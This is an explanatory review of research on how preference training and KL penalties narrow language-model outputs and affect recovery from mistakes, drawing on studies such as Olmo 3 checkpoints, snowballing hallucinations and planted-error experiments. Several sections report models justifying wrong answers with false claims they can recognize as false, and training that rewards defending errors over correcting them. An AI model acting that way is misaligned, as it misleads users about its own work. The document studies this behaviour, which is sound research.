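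The results on more realistic tasks were mixed. For open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored it with another. The average score from the second reward model was 1.17 before training, about 1.3 after training with either of two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and 1.45 and 1.60 with two versions of MARA. The average number of functionally distinct answers per question was 4.0 before training, 3.9 and 4.0 with the standard algorithms, and 4.1 and 4.6 with MARA. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the rise to 4.6 exceeds the noise, and only slightly. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under all four methods. On two drug-discovery tasks, MARA found roughly 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules for the same number of evaluations.

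### What the penalty does guarantee

Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one language model to write deceptive errors in mathematical solutions and another to detect them. To keep the errors varied, they add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus (a reward for spreading probability widely) to the first model's objective. They point out that an exponential is always positive, so any answer with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability at the optimum. They conclude that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

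Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they define collapse differently. In the three-answer example at β = 0.01, the optimum still gives A a positive probability, which is consistent with Juneja and colleagues' theorem. But that probability is only about 3 in a billion, so by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition the distribution has collapsed onto B. Juneja and colleagues also note that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weakens.

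If rewards differ by at most one point, the optimum under a KL penalty of weight β can't reduce any answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). At β = 1 that factor is 2.7, so the penalty protects variety. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and at β = 0.001 it has more than 400 digits. Including a KL penalty in training is therefore not enough by itself to prevent collapse, because its effect depends on the spread of the rewards relative to β.

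The penalty also limits what training can add. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if an answer's probability is exactly zero under the reference model, it stays zero after training. The limit is weaker in practice because a softmax never outputs an exact zero, but an answer that the reference model almost never writes still needs a large reward advantage to become common. If the reference model seldom corrects itself, corrections need the same large advantage.

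### The formula after each token

The formula so far treats an answer as a single choice, but π* is a distribution over whole texts, so the chain rule also determines its next-token probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive these probabilities for RLHF and DPO in *From r to Q*.

The derivation needs a number for how promising a prefix s is. Take all the ways in which the reference model might finish the answer from s, average exp(R/β) over them, take the logarithm and multiply by β. The result is the soft value of the prefix:

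V(s) = β log( average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions of s )

With a very large β, this is the ordinary average reward. As β shrinks, the best completions count for more, and V(s) approaches the highest reward that any completion could earn. For a finished answer, V is simply its reward. The next-token probabilities of the optimum are then

π*(w | s) = π₀(w | s) · exp( (V(s + w) − V(s)) / β )

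where s + w is the prefix with the token w added. A token becomes more probable if it raises the soft value and less probable if it lowers it. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token. The soft value carries that final score back to the tokens that led to it.

Most tokens barely change an answer's expected reward, so the optimum should leave most next-token probabilities nearly as they were and shift a few sharply. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization (2024)* found a similar pattern in models trained with DPO. A small share of tokens had very different probabilities than under the reference models, and that share grew when the penalty was weaker. The paper also warns that a penalty on the whole sequence does little to prevent extreme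 changes at single tokens.

### What happens after a mistake

Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney". For simplicity, it can now either correct itself or defend the error by building on it. The reference model corrects itself 10% of the time. Let β be 0.2, and suppose a corrected answer earns a reward of 0.6 and a defended error 0.2. The weights are then

- correction: 0.1 × exp(0.6/0.2) = 2.01
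- defended error: 0.9 × exp(0.2/0.2) = 2.45

and the chance of a correction rises from 10% to 2.01/4.46, or 45%.

Now suppose raters find the visible correction clumsy and the defended error convincing, so the reward model gives the defended error 0.6 and the correction 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the defended error only 55% of the time. Yet the weights become 18.1 for the defended error and 0.74 for the correction, and the chance of a correction falls by more than half, to 4%.

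The soft values of the prefixes also determine how often the model makes the mistake. Suppose the reference model writes "Sydney" 24% of the time and otherwise gives the right answer.

| Case | Reward: right answer | Reward: corrected error | Reward: defended error | Chance of the error | Chance of a correction after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | – | – | 24% | 10% |
| Raters favour corrections | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9% | 45% |
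| Raters favour defended errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.8% | 4% |
| Raters can't tell a defended error from a right answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 23% | 4% |

In the third row, training makes the error much rarer but also makes the model less likely to recover from it. Counting wrong answers would show only an improvement, since uncorrected errors fall from about 22% of answers to under 4%. An experimenter who inserted "Sydney" into the model's output would see only that the model recovers less often. In the last row, the raters don't notice the error when the answer defends it. The error stays about as common as before, and the model corrects it less often.

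Whether RLHF helps or harms recovery in this example depends on whether a corrected error earns more reward than a defended one, and β determines the size of the effect. The reference model also matters. If it corrected itself once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, the rewards that raised recovery to 45% would raise it to only 0.7%. The objective alone doesn't determine which response usually earns more reward. That depends on the raters and reward models, so it has to be measured.

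### How practical training departs from the optimum

All of this assumes that training reaches π*. Real training adjusts the weights of a finite network with an approximate algorithm such as PPO, and stops after a limited number of steps.

Matching π* is difficult partly because the token-level formula requires the network to compute the soft value of every prefix, meaning how well each possible opening is likely to turn out, before it has written the rest. Dymetman argues that if the network can't represent π*, a small β leads it towards a much narrower distribution. Giving the same correct answer every time is much easier to learn than spreading probability over all correct answers in the right proportions. When β is small, the objective depends mostly on the share of answers that are correct, so training favours repeating one correct answer.

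Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model that writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, which gives 27 possible sequences. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't check the rule directly. The filtered model would spread its probability over all nine correct sequences. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. A model with the same restriction could have come much closer to the filtered model, but the objective did not favor it. Transformers don't have this restriction, because they can look back at every earlier token, but he reports that even a model able to represent the target collapsed at small β because early training rewarded correctness so steeply. Starting from a model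 already trained with a larger β reduced the problem.

The way training changes probabilities can also narrow the range of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyzes training that follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps. An answer's update is proportional to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Of two equally good answers, the more probable one therefore gets the larger update.

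Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time. Solving Sinha and colleagues' equations for this case gives the correct answers probabilities of 95% and 4% by the time the wrong one has fallen to 1%. The ratio between the correct answers has grown from 3:1 to 24:1, whereas the filtered model would keep it at 3:1. This growth would explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' ordinary runs settled on one number although both numbers earned the same reward.

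With a KL penalty, the optimum in this example preserves the 3 to 1 ratio among the correct answers, so Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call such collapse inevitable and say that the penalty merely opposes it. But when β is small, the pull back towards that ratio is weak, and a real run may end long before it takes effect. Their remedy divides each answer's reward by its frequency in the current batch, which removes the advantage of being common. On a simulated grid with four equally good regions, standard training settled on one region, while the modified version covered all four.

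DPO's loss comes from the same closed-form optimum, but Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO and RLHF are guaranteed to reach equally good policies only if the networks can represent both the true reward and the best policy, and the data is unlimited. If the policy network is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy that network can represent, while DPO may not. If the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. They point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

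Trained models may depart from the optimum on recovery mainly because failing to learn it lowers the objective so little. The divergence KL(π‖π*) weights the mismatch after each prefix by how often the trained model produces that prefix. In the earlier case where raters favour corrections, the optimum makes the error in 0.9% of answers. If the model matches that rate but still corrects the error only 10% of the time, instead of 45%, the objective falls by about 0.0006 from a total of 0.95. Ordinary sampling noise could easily hide a difference that small.

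## Comparing the same model before and after each training stage

Real training departs from the theoretical optimum, so how far it narrows a model's outputs has to be measured. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Two checkpoints from one run share their architecture and pretraining, so if they answer the same prompts differently, the cause is the training between them. Differences between commercial chat models are harder to attribute because the models usually differ in size, pretraining data and post-training all at once.

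Each training stage combines a method with a set of data, so comparing the model before and after a stage measures their joint effect. That effect can also depend on how earlier stages changed the model.

### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts. They fine-tuned it on human-written summaries, then trained that SFT checkpoint further with RLHF, using PPO and a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without training the language model against it.

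To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and scored each set of 16 in three ways:

- *Wording.* This score counts the distinct sequences of one to five words, with an adjustment for the length of the text.
- *Meaning.* A neural network called Sentence-BERT turns each summary into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors, so it is 0 if all the summaries mean the same.
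- *Logic.* A classifier judges whether sentences from different summaries imply or contradict one another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

A model can lose one kind of variety and keep another, because wording and meaning can vary separately. "The café closes at six" and "At 6 p.m. the coffee shop shuts" are worded differently but mean almost the same thing. "The café closes at six" and "The café closes at seven" share most of their words and would probably get similar vectors, but they contradict each other.

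The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, but not in logic. Kirk and colleagues also pooled one summary from each post and found that RLHF made answers to different prompts more alike, though by much less. Best-of-16 summaries pooled in the same way were about as varied as the SFT model's or more so, so the reward model's scores alone don't explain the drop.

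When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, the summaries became worse, as expected, but also less varied. This fits the theory badly, because a stronger penalty should preserve variety, and it suggests that their trained models were some way from the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues describe a trade of diversity for generalization, meaning performance on inputs unlike the training data. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF produced better summaries than SFT both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which the models had not trained on. But the quality of both models' summaries fell by about the same amount from Reddit posts to news, so RLHF did not generalize better. It had a clear advantage in generalization only in a separate experiment with instruction-following models, on prompts that contained several steps. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between those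 models, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. The trade they describe therefore combines a loss of diversity in summarization, where RLHF also improved quality, with a gain in generalization in instruction following.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

That comparison starts at the SFT checkpoint, so it leaves out whatever SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started with the base model. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model. Three came from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and three from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

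The 15 tasks included summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions on contested topics, mostly with 500 prompts each. Every model wrote 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the written-out reasoning before scoring, so their results cover only the final answers. The table shows the average change in the meaning score at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

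| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The meaning score fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. For comparison, 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated meanings would score 0.53, and 15 identical answers plus one unrelated answer would score 0.125. Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different answers a set contains, from 1 to 16. The even split would have a Vendi score of 2, and the set with one unrelated answer would have about 1.3. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models. It uses the same vectors as the meaning score, so it isn't independent evidence.

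The largest loss in the Think line came at SFT, before any preference training. Someone who compared only the base and finished models might have attributed that loss to preference training. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also found that SFT and reward-based training affect diversity differently, and that the effects depend on whether diversity is measured in next-token predictions or in finished outputs.

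Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in Think to its SFT data. All 2.3 million examples came from two similar models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model trained to imitate them learns their narrow range. The Instruct examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.

However, SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. Average diversity fell to 38% of the base level after the first round of SFT, then rose to 62% of it when the developers fine-tuned the model again on broader data. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of both rounds. The same method had opposite effects in the two rounds, which supports the view that the data matter. But this isn't a controlled test, because nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data or changed only the number of teachers.

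DPO removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points of variety (37%) and 4 of Think's 38 (11%). Karouzos and colleagues explain the difference by noting that Think had little variety left to lose, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Instruct also lost a larger share of what it had left. The preference data differed too. The Instruct pairs included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

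Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points and RLVR then lowered it by 37. On IFEval and WildBench, Instruct had lost more diversity than Think by the end of SFT.

The 93% for RL-Zero is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely narrows outputs, even without a KL penalty, because most of these models had also changed little in ability. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. A version that trained for longer on code is better evidence. Its single-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, was 66.5%, against the base model's 1.6%, while its meaning score there was 0.44, against the base model's 0.41.

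Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their written reasoning to test whether it narrows the answers. They conclude that this restored diversity on no task, but their summarization scores don't support such a broad conclusion. The final Think model's diversity score rose from 0.16 to 0.32 for Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 for one set of news articles. The summaries also got worse, so the added variety may have little value.

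None of the Olmo 3 stages is RLHF in the original sense, so these results can't isolate the effect of training against a reward model fitted to human choices. Kirk and colleagues' experiment tests that step more cleanly, although it used an older model and measured diversity on only one task.

### Fewer wrong answers, fewer kinds of right answer

A model can lose diversity simply by making fewer mistakes. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly in eight of 16 samples and gives a different wrong answer in each of the other eight. If training makes all 16 answers correct, diversity falls even though the model has lost only wrong answers.

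Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers on six tasks with checkable results by computing the meaning score for all 16 answers and again for the correct ones alone. On GSM8K, the score for all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074. The second drop is about 65% as large as the first, so most of the lost variety was among correct answers.

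They put this share at 83% on IFEval, which tests instructions such as format requirements, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval. For MBPP, another set of programming problems, they give 38%, but the scores they report imply 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model. All these shares are approximate, because only prompts with at least two correct answers count, and the base model succeeds on different prompts than the trained models do. On HumanEval, the base model succeeds so rarely that its score for correct answers is based on few problems.

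The narrowing reduces how much a user gains from asking again. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was correct 56% of the time, but the most common of its 16 answers was correct 80% of the time, so voting fixed more than half of its failures. The final Think model was correct 93% of the time on a single attempt, and voting added only 0.4 points because when the model failed, its other samples usually failed too.

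Less varied answers are a disadvantage when most of them are wrong. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. The base model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for the final Think model and 19.6% for the final Instruct model. Accuracy on a single attempt was also slightly lower, at 8.6% for Think and 8.1% for Instruct, compared with 10.0% for the base model. A person who compared several answers to check for mistakes would see less disagreement, and so have less reason to suspect one.

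Each of the 16 attempts starts from the prompt, so measures of spread don't show what a model does after an error within an answer. A solution in which the model makes an error and then corrects it counts the same as one with no errors. Under the recovery model, the GSM8K results are consistent with a lower error rate e, a higher recovery rate r, or both.

A loss of variety is harder to excuse in stories, which have no single correct answer. On a set of writing prompts, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both final models, although a GPT judge preferred their stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. Think's stories became more similar in meaning but more varied in wording, with the meaning score dropping from 0.54 to 0.20 and the wording score rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

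Karouzos and colleagues also cite West and Potts's *Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity* (2025) as evidence that base models are more diverse. Unlike mathematics, tasks that call for randomness require variety as part of the correct result. A model that always answers "7" when someone asks for a random digit gives an acceptable answer each time, but its answers taken together aren't random.

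### How a model can be both less and more diverse

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that preference-tuned models have more "effective semantic diversity" than SFT models. This measure counts variety only among outputs that are good enough to use, so the result does not necessarily contradict the other findings.

The researchers wrote 108 programming prompts that specified a program's input but not what it should compute. Each model generated 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. Comparing outputs avoids relying on a neural network to measure similarity.

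Shypula and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with SFT models from the same family. The preference-tuned models scored 0.97 standard deviations higher on validity and 0.77 higher on effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs alone, they scored 1.31 lower on diversity, because more of their programs duplicated one another.

| | SFT model | Preference-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs out of 32 | 10 | 24 |
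| Different programs among the valid ones | 9 | 14 |
| Different programs as a share of valid ones | 90% | 58% |
| Different programs as a share of all 32 | 28% | 44% |

The preference-tuned model repeats itself more, but it still produces more distinct working programs because many more of its programs work. Karouzos and colleagues summarize the paper as showing higher diversity among high-quality outputs. This is true if diversity means the number of different good outputs in a fixed number of attempts, but false if it means that any two good outputs are more likely to differ.

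The formula used for programs weakens the evidence for the higher total. As printed, it compares all pairs and counts a valid and an invalid program as different. A set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 invalid ones would then score 52%, although it contains only one distinct valid program. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from higher validity. The result for valid programs avoids this problem because it excludes invalid ones.

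For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues had a GPT model rate the quality of stories and the similarity between them. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying its dissimilarity by both quality ratings. Preference-tuned models scored 1.54 higher than SFT models on this combined measure but 2.39 lower on dissimilarity alone. Whether they count as more diverse depends on how much weight quality gets, and this measure weights it heavily by including it twice. For example, if both stories' quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while their dissimilarity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.20 to 0.32.

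Shypula and colleagues don't isolate classic RLHF either. Their comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning depends on Tülu 3, in which RLVR followed DPO, because they don't pair Tülu checkpoints with Meta's own preference-tuned models.

### When the prompt asks for another view

A narrow range of answers would matter less if users could get other answers by asking for them. The prompts in most of these experiments didn't request a particular kind of answer, so the experiments measured what a model does by default. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) tested whether models could still adopt a view that training had made them less likely to express.

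The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflected opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The questions covered six pairs of values, and they trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They left questions about work and family out of the training data to test whether any change carried over to new topics.

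With neutral prompts, the models increasingly chose the side they had been trained on, even if the original model had leaned the other way. Dierking and colleagues call this default collapse. Under SFT it was nearly complete early in the first pass through the data. The researchers then told the models explicitly which value to follow, and counted a question as steerable only if the model could follow both sides. The original models did this well, but the ability declined as training continued, and declined more when the KL penalty was weaker. Both effects appeared on the new topics.

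The models' free-text answers took longer to get worse. Some checkpoints that no longer picked the requested option could still argue for that side in free text, but this ability also declined with further training.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, so the experiment shows what such training can do to steerability, but not how much steerability ordinary chat models have lost. Their RLHF version also skipped the sampling that makes RLHF on-policy. Because there were only two possible answers, they computed the expected reward directly from the answers' probabilities, so the model was never trained to continue from its own text.

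To learn why steering failed, they asked the models which of the two actions matched a given value, without asking them to adopt it. The models also got this wrong on most questions where steering failed. They understood the instruction but refused to follow it in only a small share of the failures. Further fine-tuning on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability, while the models' default answers mostly stayed on the side they had been trained to favor.

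## Experiments that plant errors in a model's own earlier output

Researchers can study what a model does after a mistake within an answer by planting an error in the text it reads as its own earlier output. They let the model continue and compare the result with a run in which the earlier text was correct.

The best-known early evidence, however, came from errors that the models made themselves.

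### Snowballing in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT.

- *Primes.* Is 10733 a prime number? All 500 numbers were primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- *Senators.* Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer was always no.
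- *Flights.* The prompt listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another. The answer was again always no.

A model that gets one of these questions wrong has to invent something specific to support its answer, such as a factorization, a senator or a flight that isn't on the list. The questions are also hard to answer immediately, because a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that the computation for one token is too little to solve large versions of the prime and flight problems. GPT-4 still began its answer with "yes" or "no" on 96% of the questions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 98%.

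Whenever a model answered wrongly, it went on to justify its answer. Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-4, for example, denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but in a separate session it correctly said that 13 does not divide 9677. Zhang and colleagues called such a claim a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false statement that a model makes to support an earlier one but can recognize as false when asked about it separately.

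| Questions | GPT-3.5: wrong answers | GPT-3.5: false claims recognized | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |

The paper reports average recognition rates of 67% for GPT-3.5 and 87% for GPT-4. It lists GPT-3.5's rate on senators as 68.6%, but the accompanying counts, 98 out of 153, give 64.1%. Correcting this lowers the GPT-3.5 average to 66%.

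These results suggest that the model had the knowledge to reject many of its false claims but made them anyway, apparently because they fitted the answer already in the text. GPT-3.5's factorizations are an exception, since it accepted most of them in the new session too.

The recognition test also has a weakness: all the numbers in the prime set were prime, so the correct answer about any proposed factor was "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would seem to recognize its errors. Zhang and colleagues do not report asking comparable questions about true factors. They also did not force a model to begin with the correct answer and check whether the false claims disappeared, which would have tested the cause directly.

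Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions reduced GPT-4's wrong answers from 1,251 out of 1,500 to 58, and GPT-3.5's from 902 to 141. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 still contained a claim that it could recognize as false. These counts leave out cases where a model made a mistake in its reasoning, noticed it and finished with the right answer, because those answers counted as correct. The experiment therefore can't show whether the prompt changed how often the models recovered from their mistakes.

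A later version of the paper, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), added the open model LLaMA-2-70B-chat, which recognized 94% of its false claims. Step-by-step prompting did not reliably help this model, and its error rate on questions about primes rose from 50% to 73% with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also wrote harder questions that combined three of the original ones, such as whether any of three numbers is not prime. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the wrong answers contained snowballed claims.

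All three are chat models, and their RLHF training did not prevent snowballing. The experiments included no base models, so whether RLHF made snowballing better or worse is unknown. Zhang and colleagues suspected two causes but tested neither. The first is that instruction-tuned models may be especially likely to copy the human habit of giving the answer before the explanation, in which case post-training would help cause the first error. The second is that pretraining data contains few examples of someone making a mistake and then taking it back, because writers revise their drafts but publish only the final version.

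### A running total with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's own earlier output. They wanted a task so easy that a model could fail only by carrying it out badly, not because it lacked knowledge or a plan. (This is a different group from Sinha, Elango and Liu, whose theory of mode collapse came up earlier.)

The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In the basic version, the user sends one word per turn, and the model adds its value to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, and the user sends them in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39.

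Sinha and colleagues distinguish task accuracy from turn accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given turn. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is correct, even if the total before it was wrong. For example, if the model replies 60 after "coach" instead of 57, and then −4 after "doubt", which is worth −64, the run fails on task accuracy, but the second update is correct because 60 − 64 = −4. Turn accuracy is therefore lowered only by new mistakes, not by old ones that the model carries forward.

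The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant turn accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to reach that point. Turn accuracy also fell during the runs, so the constant error rate in LeCun's formula did not hold.

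The decline may have occurred because models do worse as the context gets longer, whatever it contains, or because a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The two effects are hard to separate in an ordinary run because mistakes accumulate as the context gets longer.

To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and controlled the share that were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the length of the context. If only the share of wrong replies changes, length can't explain a difference in accuracy at turn 100.

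Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning. It resembles the worst case of the recovery model, in which each error makes another more likely.

Larger models coped better with length. With a correct history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. But they also lost accuracy as the share of planted errors increased. This self-conditioning may be a side effect of a useful skill. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, and larger models do this better. When the history is full of wrong totals, a model may treat them as examples and produce more wrong totals.

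A running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' annotations of failed runs by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions). They estimated that the agent had kept repeating an earlier mistake until it failed in about 20% of the failed runs on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge the cause of each failure from descriptions, and nobody had varied the errors in the history.

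### Why thinking models were unaffected

Qwen3 models write out a chain of reasoning before each reply when "thinking" is switched on. In this mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many errors the history contained, even when every earlier reply was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the developers used reinforcement learning to teach the models to think, which may have trained them to produce correct results instead of the most likely continuation of the text. Second, the chat software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and keeps only the replies, so the model may process each turn afresh. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

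The smaller Qwen3 models that self-conditioned with thinking off resisted self-conditioning with thinking on. Their weights were the same in both conditions, which counts against training as the whole explanation. Whatever reinforcement learning had changed in the weights was not enough to prevent self-conditioning when the models had to reply at once. Training could still matter in a narrower way, by teaching the models a habit they use only while thinking.

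Prompting Gemma 3 models, which have no thinking mode, to reason step by step also did not stop them from self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in both the models' earlier reasoning and their replies. They left that reasoning in the context because the models stopped reasoning altogether when the researchers removed it. This test differs from the Qwen3 test in both the model's training and the contents of the history, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered.

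The best evidence for the second explanation comes from a test that involved no training. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it kept the total correct. This works because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. It wouldn't work for a task that needed information from further back. Removing turns also shortens the context, which may explain some of the improvement, rather than the hiding of mistakes.

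Prompting the models to verify the previous total and recalculate if necessary helped less. Gemma 3 models did better in the early turns but then ran out of context because the checks took up so much text. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

There is an unresolved problem with the scoring. If the thinking models ignored their earlier answers, they must have added up all the words again to get the true total. Under the definition of turn accuracy, that total would count as a wrong update after a planted error, because it doesn't follow from the number before it. In the earlier example, a model that ignores the 60 in its history and correctly replies −7 after "doubt" would be marked wrong. Yet the thinking models' accuracy did not fall, so either they did use the last total or the scoring in this test differed from the definition.

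This also affects the main result. If the test compared replies with the true total, a model without thinking would lose accuracy just by adding correctly to a wrong number. The decline would then show that the model failed to recover from earlier errors, not that those errors caused new ones. Under the stated definition, Sinha and colleagues' interpretation of the result holds, but the behaviour of the thinking models is hard to explain.

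The experiment supports only a limited conclusion about RLHF because Sinha and colleagues do not describe how the affected models were post-trained. If any of them were trained on human preferences, that training did not remove self-conditioning, though it may have weakened or strengthened it. The paper also does not describe the reward used to train Qwen3's thinking mode, so that mode's resistance to self-conditioning can't be attributed to human preferences or to checked answers.

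A direct test would give the same altered histories to the base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints of a single model. The running-total task would suit this test because a base model could pick up the format from the examples in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not make this comparison, nor did Sinha and colleagues or the later experiments on recovery.

### A counter that stays wrong

A simpler task shows how one planted error can persist without causing others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code and a random token, and add two integers. If it had already seen the code, it had to report a duplicate instead of adding the integers. The model's replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the context.

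Without interference, the counter was never wrong in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second computer gave the same result. This is consistent with the failures on the running total, because adding one to the last number is much easier than looking up a value and adding two digits.

At about step 100, Serval then changed only the counter in the model's latest reply, making it 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number, and the counter was still exactly 10 too high when he checked it 16 to 20 steps later.

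Every one of those later replies was correct under the definition of turn accuracy. In terms of the recovery model, the error rate e had not risen, but the recovery rate r was zero for as long as Serval checked. So a model can fail to repair an old error without making new errors more often. The running-total experiment did find that second effect. On its stated definition, a history with many errors led to new ones.

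It's also unclear whether the model could have noticed the mistake, because it would have had to count more than 100 records in its context, in a mode that gave it no room to work through the count. By contrast, GPT-4 could reject its false factorizations as soon as someone asked about them.

In another set of 20 runs, Serval put a short reminder of the last correct count before each new record. The model returned to the right number in every run, typically after one step and never after more than two. The model could therefore abandon its earlier output when the prompt supplied better information. But the reminder came from a program that had access to the true count, and the model only had to choose between two numbers.

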